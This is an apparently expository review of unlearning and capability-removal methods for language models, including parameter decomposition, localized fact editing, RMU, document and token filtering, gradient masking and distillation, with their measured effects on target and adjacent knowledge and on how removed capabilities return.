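A single weight may contribute to many computations, so deleting it can disturb them all. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) instead starts from parameter decomposition, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent has the form $UV^\top$. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with $V$ and outputs $U$ multiplied by that number. If $V$ is (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 7), the dot product is 3 and the output is $3U$.

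Training optimizes the subcomponents so that the model needs only a few of them for each input, and switching off any combination of the others doesn't change the output. If this succeeds, each subcomponent performs one function, and a developer can remove that function by subtracting the subcomponent from the matrix.

Decomposing a whole model this way takes a great deal of computing. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore decompose only the part that processes chosen text, the target data, and put everything else in a catch-all matrix:

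$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{C} U_i V_i^\top + \Delta$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, $C$ is the number of subcomponents, and $\Delta$ is the catch-all, which contains whatever the subcomponents leave over. On target text, the training procedure searches for the most damaging way to switch off $\Delta$ and the inactive subcomponents, so the active ones must reproduce the model's output alone. On general text, $\Delta$ stays fully on. Training penalizes every subcomponent in use on either kind of text but doesn't penalize the use of $\Delta$, so anything needed only for general text ends up in $\Delta$.

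Training includes general text, even though the aim is to explain the target, because target text leaves much of a subcomponent undetermined. Suppose target text only produces activations whose second entry is zero, such as (3, 0). A subcomponent that reads the direction (1, 0) and one that reads (1, 5) then behave identically. But if other text produces the activation (0, 2), the first gives 0 and the second gives 10. Subtracting the second from the matrix would cause a large error on text unrelated to the target.

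### Erasing two memorised completions

The main editing test used a small transformer with 85 million weights, excluding token embeddings. The model continues the Python line "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations for these software libraries. With the two phrases as target data, the decomposition produced 248 subcomponents. Some mattered for only one phrase, and others for both. Some of the shared ones were also active on ordinary text, for example at the beginning of every line.

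Removing the subcomponents specific to one phrase erased that phrase's completion. To measure the side effects, Vigouroux and Sharkey compared the model's predictions before and after the removal on more than 100,000 tokens of general text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, stayed below 0.01, so the edit barely changed predictions on other text. A decomposition that used only the two phrases, without general text or a catch-all, reproduced both completions, but removing its subcomponents did heavy damage elsewhere.

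A second experiment tested whether the subcomponents carry these associations. In each of two pairs, the researchers swapped the directions the subcomponents wrote and kept the directions they read. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code files. The swap is more convincing than the erasure, because removing a subcomponent with the wrong mechanism could still break a completion, but swapping its output would be unlikely to redirect one correctly. The researchers tried only these two pairs, and both swaps worked.

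However, the target was extremely narrow. The swap changed what follows one phrase, and the model still predicted "np" and "pd" as before in unrelated contexts. That counts as an absence of side effects here, but a developer removing a hazardous fact would want it gone however someone asks for it. Vigouroux and Sharkey call short memorised sequences a relatively easy target and expect editing knowledge about the world to take more work.

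### Why they couldn't delete all 1,638 CSS subcomponents

Another experiment had a broader target, CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The model was smaller, with about 28 million weights outside its embeddings, and the decomposition identified 1,638 subcomponents that the model uses on CSS code. A model consisting of only these subcomponents behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. On other programming languages and English, its divergence was 2 or more, and it tended to repeat a single word.

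The 1,638 subcomponents are therefore roughly sufficient for CSS, but removing them all would damage much more than CSS, because many of them also work on other text. A circuit for writing about pathogens would similarly include the parts of the model that handle grammar.

The researchers looked for subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One helps predict the unit after a number, such as "px" or "%". Another responds to the spaces that indent a line of CSS but not to the same spaces in Python. In the three examples they show, removing the subcomponent made predictions worse on CSS and left predictions on other languages unchanged. This is encouraging, but each removal affected only one small behavior, and they didn't show that removing all the CSS-specific subcomponents together would eliminate the model's ability to write CSS.

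### How a search for few components loses spare ones

Parameter decomposition shares a weakness with other searches for a small explanation. It penalises active subcomponents, so it tends to keep only one of two redundant mechanisms. In targeted decomposition, the other mechanism ends up in $\Delta$, where nobody examines it.

Vigouroux and Sharkey propose removing one subcomponent from the full model, then removing the same one from a stripped-down model that contains only the active subcomponents. If the full model has a backup for that subcomponent, the removal should do little harm there and much more in the stripped-down model. This is a version of Wang and colleagues' completeness test that removes only one component.

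To check that the test can detect redundancy, they built a tiny model that had to copy a number, and switched off one of its two attention layers at random during training so that it learned to copy in both. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate subcomponents, and the test detected this. On the larger models, the test showed no sign of missed duplicates for the numpy and pandas completions, but some preliminary signs for CSS.

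The result for numpy and pandas is only mildly reassuring. The test works only when removing the subcomponent does almost no harm to the full model, so it can detect a spare that takes over nearly all of the subcomponent's function but not one that takes over half. Only a small fraction of the subcomponents met this condition. Some removals also did more harm in the full model than in the stripped-down one, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A developer could also repeat the decomposition on the edited model, as with ablation in rounds.

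### Editing where a model looks up a fact

Every narrow method needs some form of localization, a way to identify which parts of the model to change. Researchers disagree about how much localization helps, partly because they treat quite different methods as the same.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) divides localization methods into two kinds. Output tracing changes the activation of one component at a time and measures how much the answer changes. The other kind follows the steps the model takes to produce a fact. For example, when a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs in its early layers add information about that athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream. The paper calls this step fact lookup. Later attention heads and MLPs extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

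Output tracing tends to select the later components because they affect the answer most directly. But if an edit damages only those components, the information about the sport is still in the residual stream, and the model may use it through a different path when the question is in another format. Guo and colleagues expected that editing the lookup step would avoid this problem.

They tested the idea on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using facts about 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained linear probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, roughly layers 2 to 8. They then trained only the MLPs in those layers to forget every basketball player's sport while keeping all other facts. For comparison, they applied the same training to other sets of components.

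| Components trained | Basketball facts recalled, original wording | Recalled, multiple choice | Other athletes' sports | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Output tracing (causal tracing) | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Output tracing (attribution patching) | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
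| The whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

With attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport when asked in the original wording, but it still picked the right one from a list more than three-quarters of the time. This under-unlearning is especially misleading because unlearning looks complete on the test that matches the training data.

The advantage of fact lookup over training the whole model is smaller. The multiple-choice questions have four options, so both scores, 11.0% and 19.6%, are below the 25% expected from guessing. Fact lookup also kept 1.8 more points on MMLU and 1 more point on other athletes. The strongest conclusion for this task is that output tracing made unlearning worse than no localization, while fact lookup made it slightly better.

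The gap was much larger when Guo and colleagues changed the sports of 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes. Only the fact-lookup edit carried over substantially to multiple-choice questions, where the model gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than it did after edits to the other sets of components. When they changed every athlete in one sport to a golfer, editing most sets of components worked about equally well. Localization seems to have helped most when the target was a few scattered facts, which is also when a broad edit is most likely to affect neighbouring facts. On a separate set of mixed facts, the fact-lookup edit had slightly smaller side effects on similar facts.

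Linear probes suggest that output tracing failed because its edits left information about the original sport in the early layers. A probe on those layers could still identify the sport almost perfectly after these edits, but mostly couldn't after the lookup edit. This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers chose the lookup layers with the same kind of probe. The multiple-choice result isn't circular in this way, and the lookup edits were also harder to reverse by retraining.

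The claim that the other methods change the wrong components has weaker support. In a related experiment, the researchers switched off about 6 million weights and checked which components they were in. With causal tracing, these included 0.15% of the weights in the later MLPs that extract facts and 0.13% of those in the lookup MLPs, a difference too small to explain much.

### Separating what to forget from what to keep

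Fact lookup identifies where knowledge enters, but the same MLPs may hold facts worth keeping. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to separate the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep before training. They find one circuit for the forget data and another for the retain data, and classify the connections in each as AND or OR gates. A logic solver then looks for a way to assign each component a 1 (keep) or 0 (change) that switches off the forget circuit but leaves the retain circuit on.

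The invented capability from earlier runs if A and B are both active, or if C and D are. Suppose a useful skill needs A. The solver has to keep A, so it must switch off B to break the first route, and either C or D to break the second. B together with C or D is a cut set that preserves the useful skill. If the skill needs both A and B, the two are in conflict, and no assignment works because keeping both leaves the first route open.

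Chen and colleagues first train the forget components with the forget objective alone. They then train the conflict components with both objectives, so that the model may lose the unwanted use of a component and keep the other. An ADDER gate doesn't fit this logic exactly, because each of its inputs contributes a share. For these gates, they cautiously change every contributor to the forget circuit and keep every contributor to the retain circuit, which probably puts more components in conflict.

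Chen and colleagues report better forgetting and less damage than existing localization methods on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and unsafe responses, with fewer weights changed. Two features of the method limit what a developer can conclude from this. First, the units they call neurons can be as large as a whole MLP or one of an attention head's matrices, so "forget neurons" may contain a lot besides the target. Second, whether a component is in conflict depends entirely on the retain data, which covered only pronouns, sentiment, logical inference and true-or-false reasoning. A component that supports both hazardous and introductory virology would look safe to change because the retain data includes no virology. Chen and colleagues could test for this by adding adjacent biology to the retain data.

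The solver also runs only once, on the original model. By the second stage, training has changed the forget components, and the remaining components may have taken on different roles. No result here shows how much this matters, but running the search again between stages would be a sensible check.

### A model whose facts have a known location

These comparisons judge localization by what happens after an edit. Nobody knows which weights stored the facts, so an edit could fail because the method chose the wrong weights or because it changed the right ones badly. Checking one localization method against another doesn't help, since two methods that agree might both be wrong in the same way.

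In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this by choosing where to put the facts. They further trained existing OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on text about 1,200 fictional people, including their email addresses, phone numbers and cities of birth. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding a few parts such as the last two layers. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight.

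Three groups then serve as forget data and the other three as retain data. A perfectly precise method would change only the weights of the forget groups. According to Boglioni and colleagues, current unlearning methods fell far short of this. The models stopped giving the private details when asked, but the methods had mostly changed the wrong weights, and the details could resurface. When the researchers specified which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, it removed the details thoroughly and resisted attempts to recover them.

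This is the best evidence that correct localization would be valuable if someone could achieve it. But the artificial storage favours the informed method and handicaps the others. The forget and retain facts never share their assigned weights, so they are much less entangled than in an ordinary model. The assigned weights are also scattered at random, and a classifier could barely tell them apart from the rest. Natural facts may be easier to find, if they gather in particular layers as Guo and colleagues' results suggest. A method that relies on such a pattern would gain little in LACUNA's models.

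### Which of these results conflict

The best-known evidence against localization comes from Hase and colleagues (2023), and Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar result. Boglioni and colleagues summarise both as showing that the success of editing or unlearning does not come from targeting the weights that localization methods select. A separate question is whether the place that stores a fact is the best place to change it.

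Guo and colleagues confirm that output tracing often does no better than training the whole model, and sometimes does much worse. Their results conflict with this finding only if it is extended to every form of localization, because localization based on fact lookup did help, at least for facts about individual athletes.

LACUNA is also consistent with the negative result. Hase's and Lee's groups studied the weights that a method selects, while Boglioni and colleagues studied the weights where they had put the facts. We would expect both results if the available methods usually select the wrong weights. LACUNA is evidence against the stronger claim that location never matters, but only for facts stored in the unusual way it uses.

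CLUE tests only whether dividing the selected components into groups improves the result. Grouping could help even if the selection were imprecise, because the second stage of training directly protects the retained tasks. In B-TAP's controls, intervening on the top-ranked weights worked better than intervening on the next-ranked ones. This suggests that its scores identify useful places to intervene, but it doesn't show that the model stores harmful knowledge there.

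The most important comparison for a developer is between a localised edit and an unlocalised edit that forgets equally well. A localised method can beat every other localised method and still do no better than training the whole model, and the results in Guo and colleagues' table come close to this. A fair comparison would also include questions in a new format, where output tracing failed, and questions on adjacent subjects, where B-TAP produced unwanted refusals.

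## Broad interventions: removing a whole domain of knowledge

Narrow edits depend on finding the right weights, and B-TAP couldn't find a small set of weights for factual knowledge. A developer who wants to remove a whole field can skip that search and define the target by text about the field. Four methods take this approach at different stages. Filtering keeps the text out of the training data, and Selective Gradient Masking confines what the model learns from it to a few weights. RMU scrambles a trained model's activations on the text, and distillation trains a model on the outputs of an unlearned one.

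### RMU: scrambling activations on the target text

RMU starts with a trained model and a frozen copy of it. Let $h(x)$ be the activations that the model produces for text $x$ at one chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ those of the frozen copy. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\|h(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\|h(x) - h_0(x)\right\|^2$$

The first term pushes the activations on forget text towards $c\,u$, where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets the vector's length. Later layers then receive roughly the same vector whatever the forget text was about. The second term penalises any change in the activations on retain text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty.

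Suppose the frozen copy's activation is (3, 1) on a passage about reconstructing viruses and (2, 5) on one about Roman history, and $c\,u$ is (0, 6). The loss is lowest when the trained model's activation is (0, 6) on the virus passage and still (2, 5) on the history passage. Neither term of the loss covers an introductory virology lecture. The lecture's activations are probably close to those on the forget text, so weight changes that redirect the forget text's activations will tend to redirect the lecture's too.

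Li and colleagues first tried a more meaningful direction than a random one. They gave the frozen model one prompt that called it a novice at a hazardous topic and another that called it an expert, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice activations. They then trained the model to shift its activations on forget text in that direction, and argued that this was more precise than using a generic one.

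The two versions gave similar results. The novice version lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and its MMLU score from 58.5% to 57.0%. The random version lowered them to 31.2% and 57.1%. RMU therefore probably works by disrupting the activations rather than by giving the model a novice's level of knowledge.

The novice version lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, which is chance. Of three older unlearning methods, the one that removed the most biosecurity knowledge still left the biosecurity score at 45.2% and lowered the MMLU score by 4.8 points. The novice version updates only three layers, so it needs little memory, and Li and colleagues could also apply it to Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights. Yi-34B's biosecurity score fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, and its MMLU score fell by 3.9 points.

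They also held back 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, so the loss extended to more hazardous material. It also extended to harmless virology and computer security.

In a 2026 test, Ataee and Triantafillou measured that damage in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. After they applied RMU, the model's accuracy fell by 48.4% of its original value on WMDP and by 27.9% on the nearby subjects of college biology, virology and computer security. Methods that reduced the model to guessing produced drops of 55% to 59% on both sets, which is about as far as accuracy can fall. Relative to that limit, RMU removed more than four-fifths of the measurable target knowledge and nearly half of the measurable knowledge in the nearby subjects.

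RMU was still the most selective of the twelve methods in this comparison. It didn't change how well the model predicted general text, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about 10,000-fold on forget text and about 100-fold on adjacent text. The results also depend on the model. By Ataee and Triantafillou's sensitivity measure, RMU barely changed Qwen3-32B, and in Zephyr-7B it affected adjacent text at least as much as the target.

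### Filtering documents before training

Filtering avoids the problem of finding knowledge in a trained model, because the model never sees the text. The difficulty is the amount of text to check. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a careful classifier can't read them all cheaply. O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, designed a filter with two stages:

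1. A keyword search sets aside any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist. A language model compiled the blocklist from 24,453 documents in the WMDP biosecurity forget data. About 92% of documents pass this stage and need no further check.
2. A small classifier reads the documents set aside and removes those it rates as likely to contain the target knowledge. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 examples of hazardous-adjacent biology, ordinary biology and general text.

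For example, a notice telling people to cover their coughs might contain blocked words, but the classifier should let it through. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage with more high-quality and specialised text. One model used unfiltered data. For a second model, the "strong" filter removed every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used the classifier to keep flagged documents that were classified as harmless, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated some text.

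The measured effect on hazardous knowledge depended on the form of the question. When asked to complete a statement without lettered options, the filtered models scored at chance on WMDP's biosecurity material. On multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, is applied after training and scrambles activations related to the target. The completion test may be the better measure of knowledge, because a model can sometimes rule out wrong options without knowing the subject, but the multiple-choice result suggests the removal may not have been total.

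The researchers saw no overall loss on three tests of common sense and language or on the MMLU subjects outside biology. This result doesn't cover biology itself, where a keyword filter is most likely to remove useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents at a precision of 44%, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of flagging too much. They also replaced removed documents with ones the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant.

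### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or remove each document whole. Suppose a 1,000-token article on hydroponic farming includes 40 tokens about food poisoning, and a developer wants to remove medicine. The filter must either discard 960 harmless tokens or keep the 40. The 40 can matter because models learn from short passages. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives this example as a reason to filter individual tokens.

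Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities, which aren't measurable in models small enough to train repeatedly. They first needed labels, since nobody has marked every medical token in a large body of text. To generate them, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They selected about 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only its last word.

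This process takes too much computation to run on a whole training set, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier looks at the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" means something different in a computing article than in a clinical one. They used the classifier's labels in two ways. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but gives the model no training signal for predicting them. Token removal does the same but also replaces the tokens with a placeholder. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model can still learn something about the medical tokens by reading them.

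To compare filtering tokens with filtering documents, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, models trained on token-filtered data had a lower loss on biology text than those trained on document-filtered data, so filtering tokens removed less biology knowledge for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

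They then trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights and estimated how much computation an ordinary model would need to do equally badly on medical text. For the largest models, an ordinary model needed about one thirtieth of the computation used with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth of that used with token removal. If a token-filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, an ordinary model on the same hardware would match its medical loss in about an hour. This gap widened with model size for both filters.

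These ratios are based on prediction loss, and token filtering removes training on the same predictions that the loss measures, so Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models with questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. On open-ended health questions, the token-filtered models' answers were at least ten times less correct than the ordinary model's. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Document filtering had a milder effect on these answers. Token filtering also slightly lowered the MMLU score in biology, while scores in other subjects stayed the same.

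Filtering can also affect how easily a developer controls the model afterwards. The researchers trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused about twice as many health questions as the ordinary model, without refusing more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a token-filtered model can distinguish text it has trained on from text it hasn't. That distinction is coarse, since these models were worse than the ordinary one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

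### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped more labels at random, filtering became much less effective, and the first extra errors did the most harm. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removes anything even slightly medical. A large enough model can then relearn the lost biology from the remaining text, but in their tests aggressive filtering also worsened performance on everything else.

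Labelling tokens is also easier than it sounds. Classifiers trained on sentence or document labels filtered almost as well as those trained on token labels. A larger token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels was more accurate than the weaker one, but a document classifier trained the same way was less accurate.

More accurate labels don't solve every problem with filtering, because the classifier detects medical knowledge, while the developer wants to remove medical capability. Some text may teach the capability without containing anything recognisably medical. Other text may support both the target capability and a legitimate use, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering such text is hard to get right.

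### Selective Gradient Masking: reserving weights for the target

Filtering discards labelled text, but the model still learns from any target text the classifier missed. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the method behind the entanglement experiment described earlier, keeps all the text and uses its labels to control which weights each piece of text updates. Before training, Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of each layer for the target knowledge. In their main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons.

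| Text | When the model makes its prediction | When training computes the update | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | The whole model runs | The gradients of the ordinary weights become zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled as safe | The reserved weights are zero | Nothing changes | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | The whole model runs | Nothing changes | Both |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Zeroing weights usually disrupts later layers, but here the ordinary weights have already been trained on safe text with the reserved weights at zero, so the disruption should be small.

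The three rows also determine what happens when a label is wrong. A harmless document labelled as target trains only the reserved weights, so the model loses its content at deletion, just as it would with a filter. A target document labelled as safe trains only the ordinary weights, so the model keeps its content after deletion. The method's advantage comes from the third row, so it is better to leave doubtful documents unlabelled than to guess that they are safe.

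Shilov and colleagues measured that advantage by training models on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, as if a classifier had missed them. With filtering, the model learned a good deal of Spanish even when only a few stories were missed. With SGTM, the model's Spanish improved much more slowly as the share rose.

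In one run the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the missed text had about as much effect as 0.7% of it would normally have. With filtering this figure is 100%, because missed text trains the model as usual. In the largest model (64 million weights), the figure stayed between 0.5% and 2% until the classifier missed more than 40% of the Spanish text, and it was higher in smaller models. SGTM's English was slightly worse than a filtered model's. With a perfect classifier, filtering would have been at least as good as SGTM, which only tries to approximate a model that never saw the target.

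### Why unlabelled target text reaches the reserved weights

The procedure doesn't direct unlabelled Spanish stories to the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues explain the separation as self-reinforcing. Labelled Spanish text first trains the reserved weights to predict Spanish, so they are already active on unlabelled Spanish stories. Because a weight's gradient depends on the activation that enters it, these weights receive strong updates and become better at Spanish, which makes them more active on the next Spanish story. They probably also leave less error for the ordinary weights to correct.

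The researchers tested this explanation by giving a trained model new stories in both languages without any masking. For each story, they measured the size of the gradient in each group of weights relative to the size of the weights. As expected, Spanish stories mainly affected the reserved weights, and English stories mainly affected the ordinary ones.

The test leaves part of the effect unexplained, though. The ordinary weights received updates of nearly the same size from Spanish as from English, yet they learned very little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. That would fit the first-order account of side effects, in which even a large update has no effect on a capability if it is at right angles to that capability's gradient.

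### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The Spanish stories have clean labels and share little vocabulary with the English ones. For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues used biology in English Wikipedia, as in the entanglement experiment, and took topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. These labels apply to whole articles, so biology also appears in articles with other labels. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

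After training, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and its loss on adjacent subjects lay between theirs. It had learned more medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model, which wasn't trained on those articles, and less biology than the weakly filtered model, which was trained on them without any protection. The rise in loss was spread across biology tokens and didn't come from a few extreme failures.

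The SGTM model learned more slowly than an ordinary model. On general subjects, it matched an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. The filtered models did slightly better than the ordinary model on these subjects, because they trained on other articles in the time saved by leaving out biology.

SGTM therefore makes most sense when labels are unreliable and the target is scattered through other documents. Token-level filtering addresses the same problem, and the Wikipedia test doesn't show which works better, because its filters removed whole articles. The models were also too small to score meaningfully on WMDP, so the only evidence is prediction losses.

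### Distilling an unlearned model into a new copy

Filtering and SGTM both require a new training run with labels on a very large amount of text. Distillation requires far fewer labels. It trains a "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher", and developers already use it to make smaller models that cost less to run. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) applies an ordinary unlearning method to a model, uses the result as the teacher, and trains a student that starts from random weights. The student learns from ordinary, unlabelled text.

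Starting from random weights matters because two models can give the same outputs with very different weights. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the target text, until their predictions were nearly identical. The ordinary model still held a hidden form of the capability, which further training quickly restored. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same model had no such head start in relearning it, because the outputs it learned from contained almost nothing of the capability.

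Training from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. Each weight changes according to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales the noise, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reset). With $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a noise value of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. The damaged model then trains on the teacher's outputs until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained tasks, or until it has been through the training data once.

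UNDO is therefore broad in the weights it changes but narrow in its intended effect on behaviour. It changes essentially every weight because nobody knows which ones hold the hidden capability. Distillation then rebuilds whatever the teacher's outputs display, so the model's behaviour is meant to change no more than the teacher's did. Since the teacher no longer displays the target capability, distillation leaves that capability damaged.

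Lee and colleagues tested UNDO by removing Korean from a bilingual model, and multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced models that resisted relearning about as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining required. It needed labels for only about 0.01% of the training data. Higher values of $\alpha$ removed the capability more thoroughly, but the model then took longer to repair. Changing the amount of noise had much less effect.

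A student model distilled from an unlearned teacher can't be more precise than the teacher. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it was meant to retain and 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget. A method that pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens on forget text produced a better teacher, which solved 80% and 1.3% respectively. Distilling the RMU teacher removed the capability less thoroughly than distilling the better one. Likewise, if a teacher has lost introductory virology, its student will lack it too.

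The result on hazardous knowledge is less impressive. Lee and colleagues removed WMDP knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, by shrinking every weight by a quarter and then distilling. The average MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between removal and retained ability. The researchers attribute the weaker result to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used. That is plausible, but no one has yet shown how much a full repair would recover. A developer who already plans to distil the model for other reasons would have little extra work, because only the unlearning step is new.

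### Cost, timing, labels and damage nearby

| Method | When | Computation | Labels needed | Measured effect on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | After training | A short run of further training | A sample of target text and general text to keep | Nearly half of measurable knowledge lost in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Document filtering | Before training | Under 1% of training in *Deep Ignorance*, plus the training run itself | A decision on every document | Higher loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science after filtering biology from Wikipedia |
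| Token filtering | Before training | A small classifier run over all the text, plus the training run itself | A decision on every token | Slightly lower MMLU biology score after filtering medicine |
| SGTM | During training | About 5% more training for the same general ability | Labels on most target text and some safe text | Between the weak and strict Wikipedia filters |
| Distillation after unlearning | After training | 60–80% of retraining at the strongest setting | About 0.01% of the training data | No separate measurement; MMLU 4.88% lower overall in the WMDP test |

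The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because some cover subjects closer to the target than others do. RMU's figure includes virology, which borders directly on the biosecurity material, while token filtering removed medicine and its figure covers biology as a whole. A fair test would use the same model and target, and compare losses in neighbouring subjects once every method had removed the same amount of target knowledge. Only the Wikipedia experiment comes close, and it covers just SGTM and document filtering.

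The compute comparison also depends on whether the model already exists. If the developer is about to train a model anyway, filtering adds only 1% to the training compute. If the model already exists, filtering requires a whole new training run, and distillation takes only 60% to 80% as much compute. RMU takes far less than either, but the removal it achieves is much easier to reverse.

When the developer intervenes also matters if some users, such as vaccine researchers, should keep the full capability. RMU and distillation leave the original model available for them. SGTM produces both versions in one training run, because the developer can save the model before zeroing the reserved weights. Filtering produces only the restricted model, so the developer has to teach it the missing subject afterwards for these users. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient.

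## How a removed capability can return

Further training can restore much of what RMU removes. A model may also deduce a deleted fact from facts it still knows, read it in a prompt or a search result, or have general skills good enough to do without it. These last three routes don't require access to the weights, so they matter even if the developer never releases them.

### Why fast relearning suggests suppression

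Suppose two models both score at the 25% baseline on questions about viruses. The first never learned the subject, and the second learned it and then went through unlearning. Both then get the same brief further training. If the first reaches 30% and the second reaches 60%, the difference must come from knowledge that remained in the weights after unlearning, even though the second model had stopped using it.

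This comparison requires a model that never saw the subject, and training one takes a lot of compute. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced a test that takes less. They split the facts to be removed into two sets that shared as little information as possible, and unlearned both. Then they retrained the model on one set and tested it on the other. The retraining text didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that got them right had probably kept the answers through unlearning. With the unlearning methods of the time, retraining restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

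Sondej and Yang attribute the result to damage to general concepts. If unlearning the Paris fact mostly damaged the model's concept of "capital", then retraining on Madrid and Rome repairs that concept, and the model can recall the Paris fact again, even though the retraining data didn't include it. The stored fact may never have changed. They also note that Deeb and Roger let unlearning raise the loss on retained text by 5%, which allows for substantial damage to general concepts.

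Some of the returning accuracy may reflect better guessing. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 cybersecurity questions where retraining had raised accuracy, and in 1 of the 7 others. A model that had relearned only how multiple-choice questions tend to look would improve on some of these. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to test with open-ended questions as well.

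### When resistance means the model is broken

A model that regains little after further training has not necessarily lost the capability cleanly. Ataee and Triantafillou gave 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same modest amount of further training. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy on WMDP rose by 0.27 for the RMU version and by 0.30 for the version made with a variant called Adaptive-RMU. It rose by 0.01 or less for the versions made with gradient ascent and two other methods.

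Gradient ascent ranks among the most durable methods by this number alone because it damaged the model so broadly. Those three methods had reduced the model to guessing and raised its perplexity on general text at least 100-fold, and a model that can no longer handle ordinary English can't make much use of further training. With three other methods, the model also regained almost nothing, but only because they had removed hardly anything in the first place.

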